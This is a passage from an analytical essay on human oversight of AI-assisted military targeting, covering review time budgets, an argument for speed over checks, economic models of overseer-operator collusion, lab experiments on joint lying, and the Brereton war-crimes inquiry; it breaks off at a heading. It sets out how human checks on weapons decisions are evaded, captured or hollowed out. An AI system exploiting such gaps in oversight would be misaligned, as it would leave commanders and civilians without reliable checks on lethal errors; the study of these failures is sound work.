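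Friction with the command is harder to quantify. If overseers send back questions on 20 of the 200 files and each answer takes an analyst 20 minutes, the unit loses nearly seven hours of analyst time a day. Commanders may also come to resent the questions, particularly if their superiors do. On the third day of the Iran campaign, Secretary of Defense Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in SOF News' *Operation Epic Fury Update* (2026). An officer who has just heard that is unlikely to welcome an overseer's questions.

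Another signature on the file can also weaken the commander's sense of responsibility. The law makes commanders responsible for their strikes, but *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that it sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. To avoid giving the commander someone to blame, an overseer should record only what she checked, for example "No people visible in the images from 14 to 16 May". Only the commander then writes "approved", and each of them is responsible for a statement they were able to judge.

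Oversight also makes the force miss some targets. Overseers reject a few valid targets by mistake, and others leave during the review. A rocket launcher that needs 15 minutes to fire and drive off would always be gone before a half-hour review ended.

### When nobody can review an attack beforehand

By the fourth day of the war, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. A ballistic missile from Iran reaches a Gulf state in minutes, so an overseer who took half an hour to review the case would finish after the missile had landed.

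Engineers automate missile defence for this reason, and have faced the same objections since the 1980s. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how David Parnas resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Its designers had to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change those weapons on the day of the battle.

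A drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed poses a different problem. There may be plenty of time for human review, but nobody can reach the drone, so it either aborts its mission or continues on its own.

In both cases the overseer must approve limits on area, time and target type before launch, and audit what happened afterwards. Suppose a unit wants to send a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a box of five kilometres by four for 40 minutes, even if the drone loses contact. The overseer asks how many civilian vehicles use that area and how often the software mistakes them for targets. If the software wrongly flags 2% of tractors, and the drone might encounter 15 in the afternoon, the chance of flagging at least one is about 26%, assuming the errors are unrelated. At night the drone might encounter only one tractor, and the chance falls to 2%. Requiring a night flight therefore removes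 more than nine-tenths of the risk without changing the software. A smaller box would also reduce the risk, as would a rule that the drone may attack only vehicles with a gun turret.

The limits for a gun that defends a base might be a minimum speed for the incoming object, a direction of approach, and a ban on automatic fire towards an airliner route. Crews would switch on the automatic mode only when they expect an attack. Because of Parnas's objection, such approvals should expire after a fixed period or as soon as the enemy fields a new type of drone.

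The limits are reliable only if someone audits each strike afterward. The unit should save the weapon's sensor recordings and compare each impact with the approved box. If the drone destroyed itself along with its memory, another drone has to photograph the site. The audit can't save people the weapon has already hit by mistake, but it lets the overseer tighten the limits before the next flight. A unit that regularly brings back no evidence should get smaller boxes.

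### The argument from speed

Opponents of independent checks think these calculations leave out the enemy. In his AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Since then he has described barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks. Air University reports that he gave a team the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that a system that cuts the time between detection and attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

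The essay in The Cipher Brief makes the fullest case that human oversight slows an army down. It argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but cannot speed up a human decision. An army that leaves the decision to a person therefore moves at human speed, while an enemy that removes the person moves orders of magnitude faster. If the reviewer cannot actually verify the machine's work, the review adds delay without adding safety.

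Supporters of this view also argue that delay can kill troops on their own side. A launcher may fire at a barracks while an overseer is still studying it, and soldiers at Port Shuaiba died in an attack that lasted minutes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings into cockpits over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Finally, supporters argue that the decision must belong to the commander, who will have to answer for the dead on both sides, and that someone who will not have to answer for them should not be able to take it away.

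The point about ownership is a good reason to leave the final decision with commanders, which a temporary hold does. The cockpit example is weaker support than it seems, because a false warning makes a crew turn away needlessly, whereas a false target can kill a family. A force can therefore send warnings instantly and still check its strikes. The Cipher Brief essay itself argues that armies should distinguish reversible from irreversible actions. Where reviewers cannot verify anything, it suggests either slowing or narrowing the system until they can, or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing controls for that. Most advocates of oversight would agree with this argument against sham review.

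### How long review took in Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine offers the best support for the argument from speed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine use AI to select targets, so neither can count on a slow opponent. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn told Congress AI had cut decisions there from hours to minutes. Nobody has published how much of that time went into review. But if a whole decision takes ten minutes, it can't include a half-hour review, and many targets at the front are vehicles and gun crews that will soon move.

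The Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the opening of the Iran campaign followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning". According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before it began. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. A staff of 20 overseers could finish in five days, and a single overseer in about three months. If overseers had started when the planners did, they could have independently reviewed every target without delaying the war.

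Preparing lists of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, and with Maven much of that work took several minutes. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time for the final work on targets. Straight Arrow News relays that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency". The White House said only that the investigation continues.

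*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for a force that fears being hit, but it meant that fixed sites, which could best wait for a check, were the least likely to get one.

Planners could have moved the sites whose records carried a warning to the third day. A defender of the commanders could answer that the attack depended on surprise, and it did kill Iran's supreme leader on the first day. But surprise only required the attack to begin on time, and the building in Minab would still have been there two days later.

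Later in the campaign, review does not seem to have been the main limit on the rate of strikes either. CSIS attributes the steady 300 to 500 targets a day to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time it takes to find and validate new targets. Validation is a form of review, so checking did account for some of the delay, but overseers can review files while crews rest. According to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. Slower targeting might not have made the war go any better, but it is hard to argue that a few more hours of checking would have lost it.

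### The cost of having no check

The time overseers need to prevent one wrong strike depends on how often proposals are wrong. If overseers spend 100 hours reviewing 200 proposed strikes, 10% of which are wrong, and stop half of the wrong ones, they prevent ten wrong strikes, at ten hours each. If only 1% are wrong, the same 100 hours prevent one. Even 100 hours is a small amount of time to prevent a strike on a school, provided that overseers do stop half of the wrong proposals.

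A force without any check can't tell which of those figures applies to it, or whether its tools are making things better or worse. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. In his view, whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

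Military AI without independent records also loses trust, sometimes because people blame it for errors it didn't make. Less than two weeks after the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They may be right, but the Pentagon has published no record that would clear the software, so the suspicion remains. The maker of a good system has as much reason to want independent records as the system's critics do.

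An accident sometimes ends a programme. Albergotti notes that Uber shut down its whole self-driving programme after a single accident, and that General Motors' Cruise ended its robotaxi service in San Francisco after another. The military parallel is weaker. CSIS recounts that Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, but they objected to military work as such rather than to an accident. After Minab, the Pentagon withdrew nothing, and nine days later the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote that Maven would become a permanent programme. Armed forces evidently tolerate failures that would end a commercial self-driving service, so the threat of withdrawal is a poor substitute for review.

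### Matching review to the stakes

How much review a strike should get depends on how long the force can wait before it loses the chance to strike, and on how many civilians could die if the target is wrong. Operators should not be the only ones to judge either of these. They should give a written reason for any urgency, and a fixed rule should treat a site as high-risk if it is in a town or the evidence about it is old.

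Concentrating review on the riskiest targets takes fewer people than treating every target alike. If the 20 riskiest targets on the earlier list of 200 each get two separate two-hour readings, the total comes to 130 hours a day, or 26 people. Giving every target two half-hour readings takes 40 people.

| Time available | Few civilians at risk | Many civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds (a missile heading for a base) | Limits approved in advance; audit of a sample of engagements | Tighter limits, such as no automatic fire near airliner routes; audit of every engagement |
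| No contact (a jammed drone) | Limits on area, time and target type; audit of a sample of flights | No attack without a working link |
| Minutes (a launcher that may drive away) | Operator applies criteria that an overseer approved; audit of a sample of strikes | Overseer in the headquarters checks the latest images first, unless the target is about to fire; audit of every strike |
| Hours (a parked convoy) | One overseer, about 10 minutes | One overseer, at least 30 minutes, who can hold the strike |
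| Days or longer (a warehouse) | One overseer, 10 to 30 minutes | Two overseers with different sources, two hours each; either can hold the strike until a common superior decides |

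## Why overseers and operators collude

Two overseers with different sources should catch more errors than one, but only if they report what they find. Anyone who wants to stop the major in the warehouse case from covering for the captain has to know what she gains and risks by staying silent. Economists have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly with companies, regulators and tax offices in mind.

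### Tirole's model

The standard model comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), which describes an organisation with a principal who wants a job done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In a military, the state is the principal, the operator is the agent and the overseer is the supervisor.

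An operator's results depend partly on his effort and partly on conditions that he knows better than the state does. A strike may hit the wrong building because of fog or because the operator didn't watch the video, and the state cannot tell which from the damage. It therefore employs an overseer to find out, but she sometimes finds no proof. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and claim that she found nothing, which is believable because it is often true.

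The operator can privately offer the overseer money before she reports. He will pay up to the amount her report would cost him, so the state can prevent the deal by rewarding her at least that much for reporting. In Tirole's model, paying enough to prevent collusion is always at least as good for the state as allowing it. But prevention is expensive because the overseer's income then depends on what she finds, and a person who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The state can save money by reducing what the operator has at stake, which gives him less reason to buy her silence. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

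### A simplified version with numbers

The version below is much simpler than Tirole's. It leaves out effort and attitudes to risk, and adds a back-check of the overseer's reviews. I invented the numbers to show how the incentives interact, so they are not estimates of how often real officers collude.

- S is the penalty the operator escapes if the overseer stays silent. Here it is 100.
- k is what a favour is worth to the overseer for every 1 it costs the operator. Here it is 0.5, so half the value is lost on the way.
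- r is what the overseer earns by reporting. Here it is 10.
- p is the probability that a back-check exposes the deal.
- F is what exposure costs the overseer. Here it is 100.

Suppose p, the chance that the overseer's silence is discovered, is 20%. If she stays silent, the operator has an 80% chance of escaping the penalty of 100, so he will pay up to 80 for her silence. She gives up her reward of 10 and takes a 20% chance of losing 100, so she wants at least 30. Because she values a favour at half its cost, the operator has to spend 60 to give her 30. That is less than 80, so the two can make a deal.

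In general, the operator can buy her silence when

k(1 − p)S > r + pF

With the numbers above, he can do so until p reaches about 27%. Varying one number at a time changes that threshold considerably.

| Change | Collusion pays until p reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Reporting harms the overseer's career (r = −20) | 47% |
| The reward for reporting triples (r = 30) | 13% |
| The overseer's penalty doubles (F = 200) | 16% |
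| Favours are worth twice what they cost (k = 2) | 63% |
| The operator's penalty is ten times as large (S = 1,000) | 82% |

The last row shows a problem with using harsh punishment to deter bad strikes. An operator who faces prison will pay far more for silence than one who faces a reprimand, so if the state raises the penalty for operators without changing the overseers' incentives, it makes collusion more attractive. A separate penalty on the operator for the deal itself makes collusion less attractive. If his penalty on exposure rises from 100 to 200, the threshold falls from 27% to 20%.

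Overseers act on what they believe p to be, which may differ from the value in the regulations. *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2024) reports a large online experiment in which people could cheat over several rounds. Few cheated when the researchers asked for honesty and promised not to check, or when the researchers did check. People who did not know whether checks existed began to cheat significantly after some rounds without one. An army that announces back-checks and then stops doing them may therefore end up worse off than one that never promised any.

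A second overseer can make collusion too expensive. At p = 20%, buying the silence of two overseers separately would cost the captain 120, and he will pay only 80, so there is no deal. This is a good reason to have two overseers, in addition to the errors the second one catches. But if both come from the captain's old regiment and care about its good name, a single favour to the regiment, costing him 60, may satisfy both. Separate favours could also be enough if friendship makes each favour worth 0.8 of its cost to the overseer instead of 0.5. Each overseer would then cost 37.5 and the pair 75, which is within the captain's limit of 80.

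### Favours, loyalty and blame

A captain is more likely to reward a major with a good evaluation, a recommendation for staff college or a place on the next flight home than with cash. Cash loses value because the recipient has to hide it, but these favours can gain value. A commander can add a warm sentence to the major's evaluation in two minutes, and that sentence may decide whether she becomes a lieutenant colonel. The row with k = 2 could therefore be more realistic for a headquarters than the starting value of 0.5. In practice, k would also vary. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, derive the cost of colluding from, among other things, the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision.

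The timing of a favour also matters. *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) describes an experiment in which two people competed for a prize and could both bribe the referee who chose the winner. The bribes distorted her judgement when she could keep only the winner's, but had no influence when she kept both whatever she decided. A repeat at a market in India gave the same result. By analogy, an evaluation that the commander will write next month is more dangerous to an overseer's judgement than a kindness the commander did last year. The analogy has limits, because officers who have served together for years owe each other more than a referee owes two strangers.

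Comradeship can make a payment unnecessary. Suppose the major cares about the captain enough to feel 30% of any loss he suffers. With the other numbers unchanged, she will then stay silent without payment as long as p is below about 15%. This kind of loyalty is hard to condemn outright, since armies train people to risk their lives for one another, and they can't easily suppress that loyalty in the one officer who has to report on the rest.

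Shared blame lowers r, the payoff from reporting. An overseer who carelessly approved a bad strike cannot report the operator without drawing attention to herself, and the operator has the same problem in reporting her. Because each can ruin the other, shared blame also helps them trust each other. Collusion requires that trust, since no court will enforce a corrupt bargain. Tirole assumed that the two sides would keep their word.

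Overseers may also stay silent because they fear helping the enemy. The enemy can use proof that a strike killed families as propaganda, and the major may believe that it will bring them recruits or drive away one of her country's allies. She gains nothing personally from her silence and may think of it as a sacrifice. Some information is dangerous to publish, but she can report it to a cleared investigator without publishing it, so this fear is a better reason for choosing the channel carefully than for saying nothing.

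Overseers often lose something by reporting, even without any of these ties. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* describes a 2026 bribery experiment in which a monitor has to pay to report an attempted bribe, and the report leads to a fine only half the time. A major faces much the same choice if they expect to lose a posting over a report that the command may ignore.

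The model has no separate term for conscience, but one can add it to r. For many officers, it would be so large that no favour could outweigh it. The model's calculations apply to people who can be tempted, and an army does not know in advance who they are.

### When nobody says anything

In tacit collusion, an overseer and an operator each go along with the other because each expects the other to do the same, and neither ever proposes it. Suppose a captain sends a major a strike file with a gap in the video. The major notices the gap and approves the strike. A week later she files her own reviews late, and the captain doesn't mention it to anyone. Each now knows roughly what the other will overlook, but neither could truthfully testify that they had an agreement.

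In the simplified model, collusion is tacit when the overseer stays silent without the operator giving her anything in return. If she would lose 20 by reporting and 100 by being exposed, she prefers silence as long as the probability of exposure, p, is below 20%. If shared blame raises her loss from reporting to 50, she prefers silence as long as p is below 50%. An investigator who looks for a bribe in such a case will not find one.

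Saying nothing is also safer than openly proposing to collude. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) describe a bank cashier who wants to steal but needs a colleague to approve the payment, and so has to find a willing partner. If the cashier asks an honest colleague, that colleague becomes a witness. The captain can avoid that risk by submitting a slightly doubtful file and seeing what happens. If the major objects, the captain can call it a mistake and apologise.

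Overseers can also avoid learning anything they would have to report. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) count leaders' wilful ignorance of their subordinates' dishonesty as a form of joint corruption, and cite Volkswagen, whose top managers ignored a method of faking low emissions. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cover a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop monitoring, as well as one who lies about what she found. They showed that the principal can ignore deals to stop monitoring under some conditions, one of which is that the supervisor is likely to find something if she monitors.

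Those conditions are often missing when reviewing a strike means watching hours of video that usually shows nothing. A tired overseer benefits simply from being allowed to skip the video. Skipping it is also easier to excuse than lying, because a back-check will show that she was careless but may never show why.

### Pairs who lie together

Laboratory tests suggest that people cheat together quite easily. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put people in Germany into pairs. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw that report, then did the same with another die. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise they got nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

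Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the pairs reported a match in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported a match in 55%, so having a partner increased the lying, though many people lied without one. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, making no attempt to look honest.

The players could not talk during the game, but they influenced each other. In five of the 20 pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and the second player always matched it. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players matched every time. Weisel and Shalvi interpret a brazen report as an "invitation to lie". In one pair, after both players had reported fours for five rounds, the first reported another four and the second reported a six. The mismatch cost both of them €4 for the round, and was arguably the second player's invitation to move to higher numbers.

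Matches fell sharply, to about 41%, when the second player received €1 a round regardless of the outcome, but this was still well above the honest rate. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, although only the second player could complete a match. This suggests that military overseers may lie to help an operator who has a lot to gain, even when the operator cannot affect their salary or promotion. Lowering the operator's stake therefore helps too, as Tirole's model also recommends.

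Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main tests in Britain with similar results, and doubling the payments there did not change how much people lied. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 tasks, and in this larger set, higher payments did go with more lying. People also lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on, which is a reason to worry about an overseer and an operator who work together for months. Younger groups and groups with more men lied more too, and most armed forces are both young and male.

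These games differ from strike reviews, and people probably collude more in them than they would in a headquarters. In most of the games, lying only costs the researchers money, and Leib and colleagues found less lying when it harmed a third party. A major who knows that children are in the warehouse has a much stronger reason to speak up than a student playing a dice game. That reason may be weaker because she will never meet the children, whereas she has breakfast with the captain every day. Very few of the 21 tasks also involve one person checking another. The closest is a game in which a player claims to have rolled a target number, can send money to the person who checks the claim, and earns nothing unless the checker approves it.

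### Tests of the four-eyes principle

Banks, companies and governments often use the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, and many anti-corruption guides recommend it. It can fail badly if the two people decide together.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports an experiment in which 192 people in Munich played a bribery game over ten rounds. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which tripled before reaching the official. An official who accepted the bribe could keep it and do nothing, or pay 4 units to deliver a service worth 16 to the briber. Delivery took 24 units away from the public, represented in some sessions by other participants and in others by a donation to Doctors without Borders.

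With one official, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. Adding a second official who could also block the deal raised the success rate to 47% when each received the full tripled bribe, as with a favour that pleases two members of the same regiment, and to 42% when they had to split it. If both had decided independently and each had said yes a quarter of the time, only about 6% would have succeeded. Bribers offered more when the officials had to split the bribe, about 4.2 units on average compared with 3.2 for a single official.

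The procedure helps explain this. The officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. A "no" blocked the deal only if it remained after that. According to Schikora, arguments about profit dominated these decisions and crowded out concern for the public.

A deal with a single official also failed if the official took the money and cheated the briber, so part of the rise from 25% to 47% reflects officials who were better at keeping a corrupt bargain, rather than honest officials who turned corrupt once they had a partner. Pairs seem to have understood more clearly that a satisfied briber would pay again in the next round. This is still a concern for strike reviews, because an operator who wants a long-term arrangement would also prefer reliable partners.

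Other experiments had mostly similar results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether paying or taking bribes. German women were the exception and behaved more honestly in groups. Beck (2021) reports in *Dealing with Opportunism* that pairs lied at least as much as individuals in a dice game, even when one member was told to monitor the other and was paid separately. An honesty oath reduced lying more than the monitor did.

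Beck's result seems to conflict with the drop in lying that Weisel and Shalvi observed after fixing one player's pay. The results may differ because separate pay removes a reason to collude but doesn't give the monitor a reason to confront a partner. In the simplified model, an overseer with no reward for reporting and no penalty for silence needs very little loyalty to keep quiet.

Some evidence also supports the four-eyes principle. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. But in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff lists the principle as one of six examples of anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

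These findings do not show that one overseer is safer than two. Schikora's officials knew their partner's choice, could persuade each other and faced no back-check, so the results may not apply to two overseers who record their verdicts separately and are not asked to reconsider. The experiments are evidence against the common shortcut of having two officers from the same office review the file together and both sign.

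### What AI might change

There is little direct evidence on how AI affects collusion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how people's dishonesty changes when machines instead of humans verify their reports. The model still suggests that AI could increase collusion in some ways and reduce it in others.

AI reduces the number of people who know about a strike, because a targeting cell that uses a system like Maven needs far fewer staff. Suppose each person who knows of a cover-up has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 64% if 50 people know, but about 10% if five do. Those five probably know each other well, so the real chance may be even lower.

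Overseers and operators can also blame the software. A major who knowingly approved a bad strike can say that the system gave the target a score of 94% and she trusted it. Investigators may then treat the collusion as automation bias and send her on a training course. If that cuts her expected penalty from 100 to 20, she gains from colluding until p reaches 57% instead of 27%. The captain can use the same excuse, so he has less to fear and less reason to secure her silence. If both can blame the supplier, they may not need a deal at all.

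Better records should make collusion riskier, because a back-check is more likely to expose a lie with a system's logs than with paper files and memories. The logs make exposure more likely only if someone outside the unit reads them and the captain cannot edit them. If the captain has access to the logs, they could also help him collude, because he could see which overseer approves doubtful files fastest and send her the next one.

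## Cases in which overseers colluded with those they checked

Evidence of collusion from real organisations is more convincing than the incentive model or the dice games, but scarce because successful collusion stays hidden. None of the cases below involves an AI system, and no public investigation seems to have shown that an overseer and an operator agreed to hide an error made with military AI. Lavender and the Minab strike are the closest in subject, but the evidence points to an army routine and an outdated record, respectively, rather than collusion.

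People use "collusion" loosely to cover different problems. Some of the overseers below made a corrupt bargain. Others were captured, meaning that they had come to see things as the unit did. Still others were deferential and accepted an account because they respected the person who gave it. Prosecution can deal with bribery, but deferential investigators need training and permission to be suspicious.

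| Case | Who was supposed to check whom | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet armed forces | Political officers checked unit commanders | Shared interests; the extent of collusion is disputed |
| Australian special forces in Afghanistan | Staff officers, lawyers and investigators checked patrols | Credible evidence of collusion within patrols; mostly capture and deference among overseers |
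| US Navy port contracts in Asia | A Navy investigator's agency checked a contractor | Collusion, which the investigator admitted in court |
| US nuclear missile crews | Testers and commanders checked launch officers | Collusion among peers; commanders tolerated rule-bending |
| Fukushima nuclear plant | Regulators checked a power company | Capture, with some deliberate cooperation |

### Soviet political officers

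Russia's Provisional Government introduced military commissars in 1917 because most officers had served the tsar, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The Bolsheviks relied on them heavily in the civil war that followed. Under this system, known as dual command, an order needed both the commander's and the commissar's signatures, and the commissar could cancel the order or arrest the commander. Dual command gave overseers more power than any other system in this comparison.

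Dual command in the Red Army put a commander and a political officer, who could block each other, in charge of every unit. The Soviet government phased it out from the mid-1920s, as officers it trusted replaced those who had served the tsar. Stalin brought it back in 1937 during his purge of the army, dropped it in 1940 and restored it after Germany invaded in 1941. He ended it for good in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. Political officers then became deputies to the commanders whose orders they had once countersigned, but they still reported separately to the Communist Party.

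Western scholars disagreed about how the political officers used that line. In *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), Roman Kolkowicz described a party control network inside the armed forces and a lasting conflict between the party and the officers, a view that made the political officer a kind of policeman. William Odom, an American army officer and scholar, objected in the 1970s that the party and the army were not really separate camps, since most officers belonged to the party and wanted much the same things as its officials. Timothy Colton argued in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979) that the party's organs in the military had become a poor means of control and mostly did not conflict with commanders.

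Political officers colluded with commanders partly because they were themselves responsible for morale and discipline. If soldiers in a regiment got drunk and wrecked a truck, an honest report would embarrass the political officer as well as the commander, so both had a reason to keep the matter within the regiment, even though the political officer had a separate reporting line.

The evidence on both sides is fairly weak. Colton used the Soviet military press and the published memoirs of wartime commanders, and Kolkowicz also drew on newspapers and periodicals. Soviet censors had approved all of this material, and they were unlikely to pass a frank account of a hated commissar or a joint cover-up. *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* (Herspring, 1999), a later comparison, suggests that both sides were partly right. It found that the party controlled officers from outside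 in the early 1920s, but that the relationship became more symbiotic as officers adopted the regime's values. Capture therefore seems a better general description of the later decades than collusion. Individual commanders and commissars surely covered for each other at times, but how often is unknown.

### Australia's Brereton inquiry

Australia's special forces in Afghanistan provide far better evidence. In March 2016 the head of the army, Angus Campbell, asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), who is independent of the chain of command, to look into rumours of war crimes. The Inspector-General gave the task to Paul Brereton, a serving judge and major general in the army reserve. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents.

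The IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, most of them prisoners, in 23 incidents. It linked 25 current or former members of the armed forces to these killings and to two cases of cruel treatment. "Credible information" means roughly reasonable grounds for suspicion, not a finding of guilt. The inquiry team examined 28 other incidents in detail and found those allegations unsubstantiated.

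The soldiers hid the killings with "throwdowns", which were pistols, radios or grenades that they carried to place beside a body before photographing it. The practice probably began as a way to avoid questions after soldiers lawfully shot someone who turned out to be unarmed. Some patrols later used it to disguise murder. By 2012 or 2013, officers at troop level and perhaps one level higher suspected or knew that patrols carried throwdowns, but believed they were used only for the original purpose.

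Those officers tolerated planted pistols after lawful shootings. In doing so they accepted false reports, and could no longer tell which of the other photographs were false. This tacit collusion over a smaller lie helped conceal murder, although the officers had not agreed to conceal any and Brereton found no evidence that they knew of any.

The ties were stronger within the patrols. A patrol commander, usually a corporal or sergeant, could advance or ruin a young soldier's career. Brereton found credible information that some commanders ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". A soldier who had done this could not report his commander without implicating himself. Brereton found no evidence that any subordinate objected when told to kill unlawfully.

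### How the checks on the patrols failed

Several people outside the patrols should have noticed. Staff officers routinely embellished their reports to higher headquarters with stock phrases that showed compliance with the rules of engagement, even for lawful shootings, to keep headquarters from asking questions. The patrols learned which phrases would satisfy headquarters. One report described a dead man as an insurgent who had manoeuvred against the soldiers' cordon and had not stopped when they used smoke and flares. When tribal elders complained that soldiers had killed a local man, the officer who assessed the complaint concluded that the elders wanted to discredit the coalition and obtain compensation. The commanding officer thought the lack of witnesses was typical of insurgent tactics.

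Intelligence officers produced separate reports, which could have given headquarters a second account. But their superiors checked those reports against the operational version before releasing them. An intelligence officer told the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) that consistency had mattered more than frank advice. Some of his colleagues doubted the photographs but felt that, having been at the base, they could not challenge men who had been on the ground. Headquarters therefore received two accounts that had been made to match.

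On at least some deployments, the task group's legal officer reviewed reports before they left the unit. It was proper for a lawyer to insist that a report explain why a shooting was lawful, but everyone soon knew what the lawyer needed to read. In one case, someone added words that improved the legal position and attributed them to a witness who does not appear to have said them. One legal officer also conducted some of the first reviews of civilian complaints. Another wrote or endorsed reports that called complaints "absurd", although later evidence supported the complaints.

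Brereton thought the lawyers had mostly put a client's account into legal terms, as lawyers usually do, and he did not accuse them of intending to mislead. But many had not thought carefully about who their client was. Three told him, correctly, that it was the Commonwealth of Australia, but some lawyers dealt with military police in a way that suggested they were acting for the task group. Two legal officers from different deployments said they had no written statement of their duties. This looks like capture, and it came from the same closeness to operations that causes doubts about the Israeli Military Advocate General.

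The officers who reviewed complaints failed in a different way. An officer from the unit itself usually made the "quick assessment" and tended to look for evidence against the complaint. If headquarters wanted more, it could appoint an inquiry officer from outside the chain of command, often a reservist, but these officers tended to reach the same conclusions. One of Brereton's interviewers remarked that his own team was reaching very different conclusions from largely the same evidence. The inquiry officers lacked suspicion and investigative skill, and each examined a single incident, so no one could see a pattern.

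IGADF notes that squadron officers may have sensed that patrols were exploiting the rules of engagement, because so many of the dead were unarmed or had only a pistol, grenade or radio. An outsider could have found this pattern by counting such cases across deployments, without doubting any particular soldier's word.

The head of the military police made the most direct accusation of collusion, complaining that special forces lawyers had obstructed investigators and helped to hide or fabricate evidence. Brereton did not test every complaint, and the accusation against the lawyers remains unproven. In the investigation he discussed most fully, he found that the task group's side had been less than helpful but had not openly obstructed the police, who had themselves been confrontational.

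### How the killings came out and what changed

The normal reporting system did not expose any of this. The special forces commander had hired a sociologist to study the command's culture. Insiders told the sociologist the rumours, and the commander took them to Campbell. Even then, witnesses often told the truth only at a second or third interview. Legal protections also generally barred prosecutors from using witnesses' own admissions against them.

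Brereton recommended official helmet cameras, a safe way to report concerns outside the chain of command, and a permanent team to investigate operational incidents. He also wanted legal officers' written duties to state that they serve the Commonwealth, not the unit. The Australian Department of Defence's *Engagement of MAJGEN Paul Brereton by the Office of the IGADF* (2026) recounts that the government created an Office of the Special Investigator to pursue criminal cases. Police first charged a former soldier with a war crime in 2023. According to the Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel (2024), the special forces had begun a programme of cultural change in the four years before the report came out.

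In August 2025 a government agency passed on allegations that the inquiry had misused its coercive powers and harmed witnesses. According to IGADF (2026), the Inspector-General ordered a fact-finding exercise, which reviewed interview recordings and found no evidence of mistreatment. That finding may well be right, but the Inspector-General was handling a complaint about his own office's inquiry, and Brereton's report gives readers reason to distrust that kind of arrangement.

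Britain has a similar inquiry under way into alleged killings by its own special forces in Afghanistan. British officers put concerns in writing in 2011, but the notes went into storage, according to Prospect. A military police investigation began only after lawyers for Afghans sued the government in 2014, and it ended in 2019 without further action. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan reports in *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation* that an expert review for the inquiry found the investigation poorly led and under-resourced. Poor leadership and a lack of resources can protect a unit as effectively as collusion does, so those findings alone don't show that anyone colluded.

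### The "Fat Leonard" affair

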